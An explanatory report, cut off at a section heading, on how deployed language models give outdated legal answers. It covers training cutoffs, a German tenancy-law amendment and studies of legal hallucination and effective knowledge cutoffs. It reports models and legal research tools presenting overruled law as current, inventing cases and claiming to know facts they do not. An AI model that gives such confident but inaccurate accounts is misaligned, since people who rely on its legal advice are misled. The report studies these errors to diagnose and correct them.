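# Outdated laws and social norms in deployed AI models: how to find them and how to correct them

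## How laws and conventions go out of date inside a trained model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, including statutes, judgments, legal commentaries, company handbooks, advice columns and everyday discussion of how people ought to behave. This lets it answer questions about laws, official and company policies, professional guidance and social conventions. But the collection stops at some date, and the model stays in use for months or years afterwards while legislatures, courts, organisations and ordinary people change the rules. An answer that was right when the developer gathered the data can therefore be wrong by the time somebody relies on it.

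During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, until its predictions fit the training documents well. The developer then freezes the weights, so every later answer uses the same numbers, whatever the user types. What a model learns about a legal provision depends on how often people wrote about it and in what words. A rule that stood for twenty years therefore affects the weights much more than an amendment from the last weeks of the data, and the weights contain no table of statutes with dates to show which is current.

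### From cutoff to retirement

A model's *training cutoff* is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, one of the company's strongest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes both a training cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Developers have reason to distinguish the two because a model's *effective cutoff*, the date to which its knowledge of a particular subject reaches in practice, is often earlier than the stated training cutoff.

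A model is released months after its training data ends because the developer first has to train it, train it further to hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests, and test the result. Engineers also have to build and check any safeguards, such as the ones Claude Fable 5 launched with, which hand queries on some topics to a different model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of the model's training data and 9 June as its release date.

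A model spends more time going out of date after its release than before it. Companies build products on a particular model, and a replacement may behave differently in ways that affect those products, so Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page advises customers to test the new model well before the old one's retirement date. OpenAI lets customers keep using a "deprecated" model until it shuts down. Developers eventually retire models because each one costs money to keep running, but a model whose weights anyone can download has no retirement date.

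The table sets out four such lifetimes. Its dates come from the two Anthropic pages just named, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and from a help page, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

| Model | Training data ends | Released | Retirement | Age of the newest data at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 28 months |
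| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | October 2025 | still active in early December 2026 | 16 months so far |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | not before 9 June 2027 | at least 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | not before 1 September 2027 | at least 14 months |

Even these figures can be too low. Anthropic kept Opus 3 accessible after retiring it, and the help page still listed the model in mid-2026, almost three years after its training data ended. A newer model doesn't always have more recent training data. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, ten weeks after Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for both, so a company that switched to the newer model got no more recent knowledge of the law.

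### How a rule changes

Legislatures enact, amend and repeal statutes. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves several versions of a provision on the same legal question. The *version in force* on a given date is the text that was legally valid on that date.

Germany's Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act of October 2024, the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024), shows most of the ways a law can change. Most of its 74 articles amend existing statutes, often by a word or two. Article 43 repeals the statute on hard-coal subsidies, and Article 73 repeals an East German ordinance on craft cooperatives that had outlasted East Germany by 34 years. Some of the amendments have no practical effect, such as one that corrects the spelling of the German word for a bill of lading, and a model can miss these without harm. Others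 change a right, a deadline or an amount, and a model that relies on the older text will reach the wrong result.

Each provision of a statute has a commencement date, which the legislature can set later than the day it passes the statute. Article 74 of the German act sets the general date as the first day of the quarter after publication. The Federal Law Gazette published the act on 29 October 2024, so that date is 1 January 2025. Many provisions have their own dates, and the act has eleven commencement dates in all, from 1 January 2024 (backdated) to 1 January 2030. Somebody who asks in 2026 about a provision with a 2030 date needs the old text, although the new text has been public for two years and may well be in the model's training data.

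New law does not normally apply to earlier events, a principle lawyers call *non-retroactivity*. The *governing date*, which determines which version of the law applies, is usually the date of the relevant events, even if the lawsuit comes later. Huang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016. A new statutory framework took effect in 2021, but the older law may still govern the guarantee. A legislature or a high court can make exceptions and apply new law to old events, for instance to fill a gap in the earlier law or to protect the parties better.

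The German act has departures of both sorts, so the date of a change is not enough to determine which version applies. The act relaxed the form required for long commercial leases, but leases that already existed on 1 January 2025 remained under the old requirement for another year unless the parties amended them sooner. In the summer of 2025, two neighbouring shops could therefore be subject to different versions of the same section. For invoices, the act instead applied the new rule to existing documents. It cut how long businesses must keep invoices from ten years to eight, including invoices from before the change if the old period had not yet run out.

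Courts change law too, especially in common-law countries such as England and the United States, where earlier decisions bind later ones. A higher court can overrule a precedent, declaring that it is no longer good law. The US Supreme Court did this in June 2024 to its 1984 *Chevron* decision, on how far judges should defer to government agencies. An overruled judgment stays in the law reports in its original wording. It is training data, and so are the later judgments and textbooks that relied on it, which in the case of *Chevron* span forty years. Overruling is also hard to reconcile with non-retroactivity, because courts usually apply the new reading to the case before them, whose facts are already in the past.

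Organisational policies change in a less orderly way, because an organisation can replace its policy whenever it likes, often by overwriting the page, and may keep no public copy of the old one. For example, in Anthropic's list of retired models, the entry for the notice of 4 September 2024 recommends replacing the first Claude models with a model whose identifier bears a date in October 2025. The company must have updated the recommendation later, under the old heading. The original recommendation is no longer on the page, and a reader who didn't notice the mismatched dates would mistake the current one for it.

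Conventions have no official text to amend. English law firms long opened letters to one another with "Dear Sirs". Many have dropped it, some of them years apart, and others still use it. The change had no commencement date, and for much of that time both forms were acceptable to some people. This makes it hard to say when a model's answer about a convention has become outdated, which is one reason researchers have measured the problem mostly on statutes.

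### A tenant's email

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a small hypothetical case for testing language models on German statutes. On 10 February 2025, a tenant receives a termination notice from the landlord. The tenant cannot find another flat and, on 20 February, emails the landlord to object on grounds of hardship. The landlord rejects the objection because it was not a letter signed by hand. The question is whether the objection is valid.

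The answer depends on section 574b of the German Civil Code. Until the end of 2024, a tenant had to object *schriftlich* (in writing), which in German law means on paper with a handwritten signature. The Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act replaced *schriftlich* with *in Textform*, which requires only a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, so an email is enough. The change took effect on 1 January 2025, with no special rule for existing tenancies. The email is therefore valid and the landlord is wrong, though the landlord would have been right two months earlier.

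The legislation took several months. The government's draft, the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Entlastung der Bürgerinnen und Bürger* (2024), is dated 15 March 2024. Parliament adopted the bill on 26 September, according to the Bundesrat's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), and it was published a month later. Training data that ends in the autumn of 2024 may include the bill, or even the finished act. It will include far more text from the two decades when the signature was compulsory, and that text was still correct on the cutoff date.

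If the tenant asks such a model without a search tool, the likely answer is that section 574b requires written form, that an email lacks the necessary signature, and that the landlord may ignore the objection. The section exists, the requirement used to apply, and the reasoning is sound, so neither a tenant nor a lawyer who had missed the amendment would find the answer odd.

How much harm this does depends on when the tenant asks. Haufe, a German legal publisher, explains that if the landlord's notice mentioned the right to object, the tenant must use it at least two months before the notice period ends. Otherwise the landlord can refuse to continue the tenancy for that reason alone. In a tenancy of less than five years, notice received on 10 February takes effect at the end of May, so the deadline is 31 March. A tenant who asks the model in late February will post a signed letter, which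 satisfies the new rule as well as the old one, and is out of pocket by the price of a stamp. A tenant who asks in April will hear that the only objection sent in time was void. That tenant may well move out, giving up a claim that a court would have had to weigh against the landlord's interests. (Had the notice not mentioned the right at all, the tenant could still object at the first hearing of an eviction suit, and the mistake would be easier to repair.)

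A landlord who trusts the same answer may sue for eviction, expecting to win on a point of form, and find that the argument fails. Either way, the person who relied on the answer bears the loss first. It is uncertain whether they can shift any of it to the developer or to the operator, the company that offers the model to its users, and a tenant who never learns of the amendment will not raise that question.

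Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the models that Prior and colleagues tested, shows that a newly released model can already be out of date. They place the end of its training data before November 2024. The date in its identifier is 19 February 2025, the day before the tenant's email, and Anthropic retired it exactly a year after that. The signature requirement had lapsed before the model's release, so what it had learned about this rule was out of date for every customer.

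A model that has missed an amendment can still give the right answer. Deutscher Mieterbund (2025), the German tenants' association, lists a tenant's right to inspect the receipts behind a bill for running costs among the changes of 1 January 2025. Tenants already had this right under a general section of the Civil Code, but it now has its own provision. An older model would correctly answer that the landlord must show the receipts, but would cite the wrong section.

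### Names for the errors and the remedies

The model's reply to the tenant is a *stale answer*. A stale answer applies a law, policy or convention that has since been amended, repealed or abandoned, in a case where the newer rule governs.

The opposite mistake, the *newer-law error*, is applying a newer law to facts that an older version governs. If the tenant had sent the email on 10 December 2024 and the dispute had reached a court the following summer, the old section 574b would govern and the email would not be enough. A model that has learned the new wording makes this error if it treats the objection as valid. A model can be prone to both mistakes, and correcting one may make the other worse. For example, an instruction always to use the latest law would produce the right answer in the February case but the wrong one in the December case.

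A *fabricated authority* is a case, statute or quotation that never existed. The model would have fabricated an authority if it had supported its reply with a Federal Court of Justice judgment under a case number that the court never assigned. Changes in the law don't cause this kind of error, and updating the model's knowledge would not reliably prevent it.

Researchers have not settled on names for the two timing errors. Prior and colleagues call the first "post-cutoff staleness" and the second "recency bias". Huang and colleagues call the second an "old-to-new error", and "temporal misgrounding" is also in use. The rest of this report uses "stale answer" for the first error and "newer-law error" for the second.

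Three remedies also come up often. With *retrieval*, software finds relevant documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model. A *system prompt* is text the operator places before every conversation. It can state today's date and list recent changes in the rules. *Retraining* means training the model further on newer documents, which changes its weights, or building a new model.

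## Telling an outdated answer from an invented one

Lawyers and researchers use *hallucination* for several kinds of legal error, and most published error rates do not show how many errors involve outdated law. Anyone correcting a model needs this breakdown, because outdated answers and invented cases require different fixes.

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, distinguish answers that conflict with the user's prompt, answers with no basis in the training data, and answers that are false about the world. The reply telling the tenant that an objection needs a handwritten signature has a solid basis in the training data but was false under German law by February 2025. An invented judgment is false and has no basis in the training data. Dahl and colleagues measured only whether answers were false about the world, so their totals count both errors the same way.

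### What the early error rates contain

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and sent more than 800,000 questions about them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The fourteen tasks ranged from naming the court that decided a case to stating its central holding, the legal principle it stands for. On direct questions with a verifiable answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. The developers have long since replaced all four models, so these rates are out of date, but *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites the 58% figure.

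A model can answer a question about overruled cases wrongly without relying on outdated law. In one task, researchers asked models for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled each of 279 of its earlier decisions. Depending on the model and the prompt, 73% to 98% of the answers were wrong. But the question already included the fact that the case was no longer good law, and the scoring accepted only the exact year. The overrulings run from 1810 to 2022, so nearly all of them were in print long before anyone collected the training data. A wrong year therefore means that the model failed to recall an old fact or made one up, and newer data would not have helped much.

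The team also used a leading question, asking when the Court had overruled each of 1,000 cases that it had never overruled. PaLM 2 supplied a year every time, GPT-3.5 82% of the time, GPT-4 53% and Llama 2 only 3%. But on a similar question, about dissents that the named judge had never written, Llama 2 often avoided the false premise by denying that a real case or judge existed. Reporting a change in the law that never happened is the opposite of giving an outdated answer, and it can mislead someone who is checking whether a rule is still current.

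For some of the harder tasks, no database held the answers, so the researchers asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counted contradictions. A model that doesn't know the answer tends to invent different details each time. But if thousands of training documents state a repealed rule, the model should give much the same answer every time, so this method will probably miss most stale answers. GPT-4 made a consistent error of the kind this method misses when asked what happened to cases after the Supreme Court decided them. It kept answering that the litigation had ended with the Court's decision, although the Court sends many cases back to lower courts, so its answers contradicted each other only 8% of the time.

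The study offers only indirect evidence on outdated law. The models made the most mistakes on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and the fewest on cases from 1953 to 1969. Dahl and colleagues suggest that a model's best performance may lag several years behind current doctrine.

### Overruled law in commercial research tools

Legal publishers promoted retrieval as the solution to hallucination, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims on Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 answering from memory for comparison. They registered their 202 questions before running the test, so that they could not pick questions to suit the results, and scored every answer by hand.

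The journal version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), counts an answer as a hallucination if it is factually wrong or cites a source that does not support it. By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six and Westlaw's tool on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

Seventy of the questions concerned particular jurisdictions or changes over time, and hallucination rates were slightly higher on these. Several errors presented overruled law as current. Lexis+ AI stated that police may search parts of a car if the driver cannot produce identification, and cited *People v. Lopez*, in which the California Supreme Court overruled its earlier decision allowing such searches. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" standard applies to abortion regulations, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned that standard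 in *Dobbs* (2022). The title of one of the three articles it cited mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*.

Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated propositions from overruled or reversed cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the statement first, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag. Westlaw uses red flags to warn that a decision may no longer be good law, so if they are right, the reader lost the best clue that the statement was outdated.

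The Lexis and Practical Law errors are failures in using retrieved text. The documents the tools cited already reported the change, so a later training cutoff would not have prevented the errors.

The journal version gives only a rough upper limit on the share of answers that rely on outdated law. It traces 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23% of Westlaw's at least partly to "inapplicable authority", which covers both overruled cases and law from the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute. Even if all these errors involved overruled law, they would make up only about 6% to 8% of all answers. The real share is presumably smaller, although the researchers may have classified some misread overrulings as "reasoning error".

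The products have changed since 2024, so *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (beSpacific, 2026) advises caution with the study. But it also reports a court decision of 3 April 2026 that found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a federal case from October in which a filer admitted relying on one of Westlaw's AI tools for legal propositions without checking them.

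Later studies of general-purpose models have mostly measured fabrication. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that matched no real case, or carried the wrong case name, fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. A citation to a real but overruled case would count as correct, so outdated answers could have become more or less common over this period without changing the figures. Tests on amended statutes, such as the one by Prior and colleagues, measure outdated answers directly.

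### Reading an overruling decision

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models recognise an overruling when given the decision that made it. They collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each consisting of a precedent and the later decision that explicitly overruled it, and gave five models the full text of the later opinion. The median opinion was about 17,600 words long. This tests reading rather than memory, but it is relevant to outdated law because several remedies involve giving the model the newer text.

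Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified what the opinion had overruled 73% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 71%. The other three models were right 33% of the time or less. Some wrong answers named only one of several overruled cases, and others named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule. When the models were given both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 42%, because Gemini answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs.

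Accuracy was lower on older opinions. GPT-5 identified the right case in 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of those before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and mostly modern training data. But the oldest group has only 17 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 75% to 65%.

Zhang and colleagues then reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly every time, but they needed only the years of the two decisions to do so, since a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet. The researchers conclude that models rely on shallow date logic instead of legal comprehension.

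The results do not support a claim that strong. The perfect scores show that dates were enough to answer the reversed question, but not how the models handled the others. At least one model did not use dates where they would have helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case, which the opinion does not mention.

The design also leaves out later cases that discuss an earlier one without overruling it, which is the situation people checking old precedents meet most often. The models date from mid-2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so current models would probably score higher.

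### What court records count

The French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. With a few exceptions, it covers only cases in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By October, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

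The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School notes that Charlotin's database classifies reliance on overturned cases separately from fabricated cases, false quotes and misrepresentations. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quote and seven misrepresented cases, and nothing outdated. The entry for *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado case from November 2025, lists four fabricated cases, four misrepresented ones and one instance of outdated advice, which relied on repealed law. The database's main page gives no totals by category, but readers can download the data and count the entries to work out the proportion.

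Any such count would be too low. Judges have good reason to suspect AI when they cannot find a cited case anywhere, but when an argument relies on a repealed statute, they will more likely suspect a careless lawyer or an old textbook, since lawyers made that mistake long before language models existed. The case then never enters the database. The database also misses the many outdated answers that people act on without going to court, as the tenant might by moving out.

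Courts are writing their new rules mainly to address fabrication. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in late May to require filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed that whoever signs a filing vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A lawyer who accurately quotes *Chevron* as if it were still binding could arguably satisfy both requirements, though older professional duties would still forbid citing it that way.

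### Does the source support the claim on this date?

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should judge a legal answer by its *warrant*. They define warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the court and the date. A claim has warrant if the authority meets five conditions:

- it exists;
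- it supports the claim;
- it applies in the given context;
- it is current on the date of analysis;
- it has the legal status that the answer gives it, so that a dissent, for example, does not pass for a binding ruling.

The evaluator checks every claim that could change what the user does, such as one about a deadline or a duty.

Their main example is a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A model answers yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day deadline, but the rule's next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A check for fake citations would miss this error because the rule is real and on the right subject.

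Such a check would also pass the answer to the tenant. Section 574b exists and required a signature for many years, so the answer fails only the condition on dates. Even a more thorough citation check can miss this kind of error. Liu and colleagues built a test for citation checkers around five types of error from real filings: a case that does not exist, a mismatched case name, a wrong page number, an altered quotation and a misrepresented holding. Their best system, using GPT-5, found 84% of the planted errors, though with many false alarms. A checker that looks only for these errors would miss an accurate quotation from an overruled case.

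Checking that the cited case is still good law is not always enough either. In a trial before their main study, Magesh and colleagues received an answer from Lexis+ AI that again relied on the undue burden standard. The linked case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, was real and no court had overturned it. But the answer took the standard from that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which *Dobbs* had overruled. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, could show *Reynolds* as valid even though the rule in the answer was no longer law. An evaluator who checks the claim itself against the law on the date of the answer would catch the error.

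The warrant test can miss errors in which an answer wrongly applies a newer law. If the tenant's email dates from December 2024 and a lawyer analyses the dispute the following summer, the new section 574b is current on the date of analysis, so an answer that wrongly applies it meets the condition that the source be current. The evaluator can still reject the answer because the new text does not apply in context, but only by noticing that the events happened before the new section took effect. It is safer to record the governing date separately and test the source against that date.

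The evidence for the approach is also thin so far. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and 18 answers themselves and labelled 42 pairs of claims and sources. This shows that the labels can separate warranted answers from merely well-cited ones, but not how often real models fail. They expect the test to add most on misused sources, legal status and the stage of a case, and somewhat less on jurisdiction and time. The test is expensive to use because someone with legal training has to confirm the important judgments. It also does not explain why an answer is outdated, which someone needs to know to choose a remedy.

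### A diagnostic procedure

Asking four questions in order separates the errors and points to a remedy for each. The questions apply to one claim at a time because one answer may contain both an invented case and a repealed statute.

| Question | Answer | Diagnosis | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | No | Fabricated authority | Look up every citation in a legal database before anyone relies on it |
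| Did any version of the source ever say this? | No | Misreading of a real source | Give the model the full text, then compare the claim with the passage |
| Was that version valid on the governing date? | No, it took effect later | Newer-law error | Establish the governing date and retrieve the version in force then |
| Was that version valid on the governing date? | No, it had already lapsed | Stale answer | Go on to the last question |
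| Did the rule change before or after the training cutoff? | After | The model could not have learned of the change in force | Supply the new rule through retrieval or the system prompt, or retrain |
| Did the rule change before or after the training cutoff? | Before | The older text probably outweighed the newer | Put the current text in front of the model; a slightly later cutoff may not help |

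If the source was valid on the governing date, timing did not cause the error, and the next things to check are jurisdiction and legal status.

People are most likely to skip the second question. Someone who looks up section 574b today finds that an email is enough and may conclude that the model invented the signature requirement. They might then switch to a model with a lower hallucination rate, which could give the same outdated answer if its training data ends at about the same time. To avoid this mistake, the checker needs the older versions of the provision or, for a precedent, a citator.

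Asking the model the same question several times gives another clue, though a weak one. If the cited case changes with every attempt, the model is probably inventing it. A constant answer suggests a basis in the training data, but Dahl and colleagues found that the models they tested often repeated the same wrong answers.

The last question can be hard to answer for a change close to the cutoff. If the training data ends after an amendment is published but before it takes effect, a gap of two months for section 574b, the data may include the new text but almost nothing written by people applying it. The checker should compare the cutoff with both dates. It is best to assume that the model has missed a change from the last months before the stated cutoff until a test shows otherwise, because the effective cutoff is often earlier.

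If the tool uses retrieval, the checker should also look at the documents the tool retrieved. If they contain the current rule but the answer still applies the old one, as with Lexis+ AI and *Lopez*, the model used the documents incorrectly, and adding more recent ones will not correct the error.

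## Finding where a model's knowledge of the rules ends

Whether a model could have learned of an amendment depends on how recent its knowledge of that body of law is. The developer's stated cutoff is the obvious place to start. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers publish this date to warn users when answers may become unreliable, and that it does not guarantee what the training data contains.

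Developers also mean different things by the cutoff date. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the documentation of ten models. Anthropic gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a reliable knowledge cutoff five months earlier than its training cutoff. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but adds that the model's knowledge of some domains stops at January 2025, so a law firm would have to find out whether law is one of them. OpenAI says some of GPT-6 Astra's training data may date from as late as 6 August 2026, more than three months after the stated cutoff. The researchers found no date for four of Alibaba's Qwen models.

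Even an exact training cutoff date would show only when the data ends, and a model can learn much less from the last year of its data than from earlier years.

### Which version of a document fits best

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a model whose knowledge of the tax code stops at 2022, although its developer advertises a 2023 cutoff. A layperson who relies on the model for tax advice doesn't realise that the advice is outdated. The researchers measured the same mismatch in models' knowledge of Wikipedia articles.

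Their method uses *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Software splits the text into N tokens (words or pieces of words) and records the probability p that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p). A perfect prediction scores 1, and worse predictions score higher. A model usually predicts a text better if its training data included that text, especially if it included many copies.

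The researchers took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected one version of each per month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the most extreme results and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three models trained on the Pile, a text collection that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, best fitted the Wikipedia versions from that month. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best fitted versions from mid-2019.

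Because this training data is public, Cheng and colleagues could search it for the reasons. They found two:

- **Old pages in new web crawls.** Developers take much of their data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl made in 2023 still contains copies of Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023.
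- **Old copies that survive deduplication.** Developers run software to remove repeated documents, but it misses many. Two copies of an article on the Qing dynasty survived in one dataset because their footnote numbers differed. RedPajama's data contained the same text about the actor Adam Sandler ten times.

The Pile shows how much the number of copies matters. Its makers deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp low point in March 2020 was gone and the best fit was earlier.

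Statutes probably have the same problem, since few people who wrote about the old section 574b will go back and correct their pages. A developer who adds the current Civil Code to the training data adds only one copy of the new wording to data that already contains many copies of the old wording.

In principle, a researcher could run the same test on monthly versions of a civil code. But the test requires the probability of every token, which companies often don't provide for commercial models. Statutes also change far less often than the most edited Wikipedia pages. Two successive versions of a code may differ by only a few words, which would barely affect the average, and the best-fitting version would not show whether the model had learned a particular amendment.

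### Scores on dated events

A test that needs only the model's answers works on commercial models too. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, built one from news reports:

1. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions about them.
2. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. One asks who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They rejected questions that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.
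3. They put every question to each of 35 models, with an instruction to write "I don't know" rather than speculate.
4. A language model compared each answer with the correct one and scored it from 0 to 2. Its scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.
5. An algorithm called PELT searched the scores, in order of date, for points where the average changed abruptly. It applies a penalty for each extra point, so it adds one only if that improves the fit enough, and nobody has to specify the number in advance.

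For GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, Pęzik and colleagues give a declared cutoff of July 2024. (Another study, *Re-Search* (2026), gives June.) The algorithm found a single drop, in September 2023, when the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. An operator could choose among these three dates, which span almost three years, and the declared date is ten months later than the measured one. The score was low even before the drop, which shows that the model missed many events from well before its effective cutoff.

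Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped twice. It was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop is close to the declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop marks the end of the initial training data, and that the developer then trained the model on a smaller amount of newer text.

In some models, a drop may mark the end of a first round of training. But the algorithm dates a drop to February 2023 in more than a dozen models from nine developers, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended their first round in the same month. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in web data that all the developers used, would explain the coincidence better. Whatever the cause, a model with two drops has a long period in which it knows some events and misses others, and a single cutoff date doesn't show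 this.

### Newer models and other subjects

Measurements on newer models look better at first. Li and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, on economic policy, industries and markets in China and the United States. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that stays at a high level, declines, then stays at a low level. Accuracy reached the low level in the month of the stated cutoff for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two months after the stated cutoff for GPT-6 Astra.

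But somebody who has to rely on the answers should go by the month when accuracy starts to fall, not the month when it reaches the bottom. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff of June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's began to fall in November 2025, three months before its stated cutoff. Operators are most likely to mistakenly trust a model's answers about rules that changed during the decline.

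The date also varies by subject and country. Haiku 5.5's accuracy reached its low level in March 2026 on market movements and in August 2026 on economic and policy news. August is after the end of its training data, so these estimates are approximate. The model was about seven percentage points more accurate on English questions about the United States than on Chinese questions about China. A result for US federal law may therefore be a poor guide to German tenancy law.

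The table compares dates from Pęzik and colleagues with dates from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions.

| Model | Stated by the developer | Given by the model when asked | Measured on news events | Measured on US financial facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | First quarter of 2023 |
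| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Drops in February and September 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Not tested | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | Drops in February 2023 and December 2024 | Not tested |

Llama's knowledge of financial facts ended about two years before its knowledge of the news, though part of that difference may come from how the two teams defined the end of knowledge. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models on economic outcomes and found effective cutoffs up to eight months before the stated ones. Jia argues that users should measure the cutoff on the task they care about. For law, that means testing on amendments.

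### Why asking the model is a poor test

A model has no record of when its training data ended. It answers a question about its cutoff like any other, from patterns in its training text and from whatever the developer trained it to reply. If the developer trained it to give the official date, as may be the case with Llama 3.3, the answer adds nothing to the documentation. Otherwise, the model may repeat a date from text about another model. People often quoted September 2021, the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. That is probably why GPT-OSS-120B and OpenChat 3.5, a model from a different developer, both gave this date.

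The prompt can change the answer as well. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, a month later than the official date, and it correctly answered 15 November. The model might have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Still, a model that denies knowing about an amendment may have learned it. (The verb tense a model uses for an event gives a less direct estimate of its cutoff, which a later section covers.)

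Qian and colleagues tested, fact by fact, whether models can tell what they know. Each multiple-choice question listed every possible value twice, once labeled "I know this value" and once labeled as a guess. They measured accuracy separately, using the same values without the labels, and excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's number. GPT-5 was right on 76% of the remaining facts but chose an "I know" option only 38% of the time. On the facts it said it was guessing, it was still right 61% of the time, while random guessing would give about 27%.

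These figures somewhat exaggerate how much GPT-5 understates its knowledge. It knew about two thirds of the facts, rather than three quarters, once lucky guesses are accounted for. Recognising a share price among four options is also easier than recalling it, so a model could correctly answer that it did not know the price and then pick the right one.

The researchers worry about hidden knowledge because it makes a model look good at predicting markets when it is only remembering them. For people who rely on a model for legal advice, the greater danger is the opposite error, where the model claims to know something it doesn't. Llama 3.3 continued to choose "I know" for facts dated as late as early 2023, seven quarters after its measured knowledge ended. Two small Qwen models chose it for about 70% of the facts and were right on fewer than 40%.

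### Declining to answer

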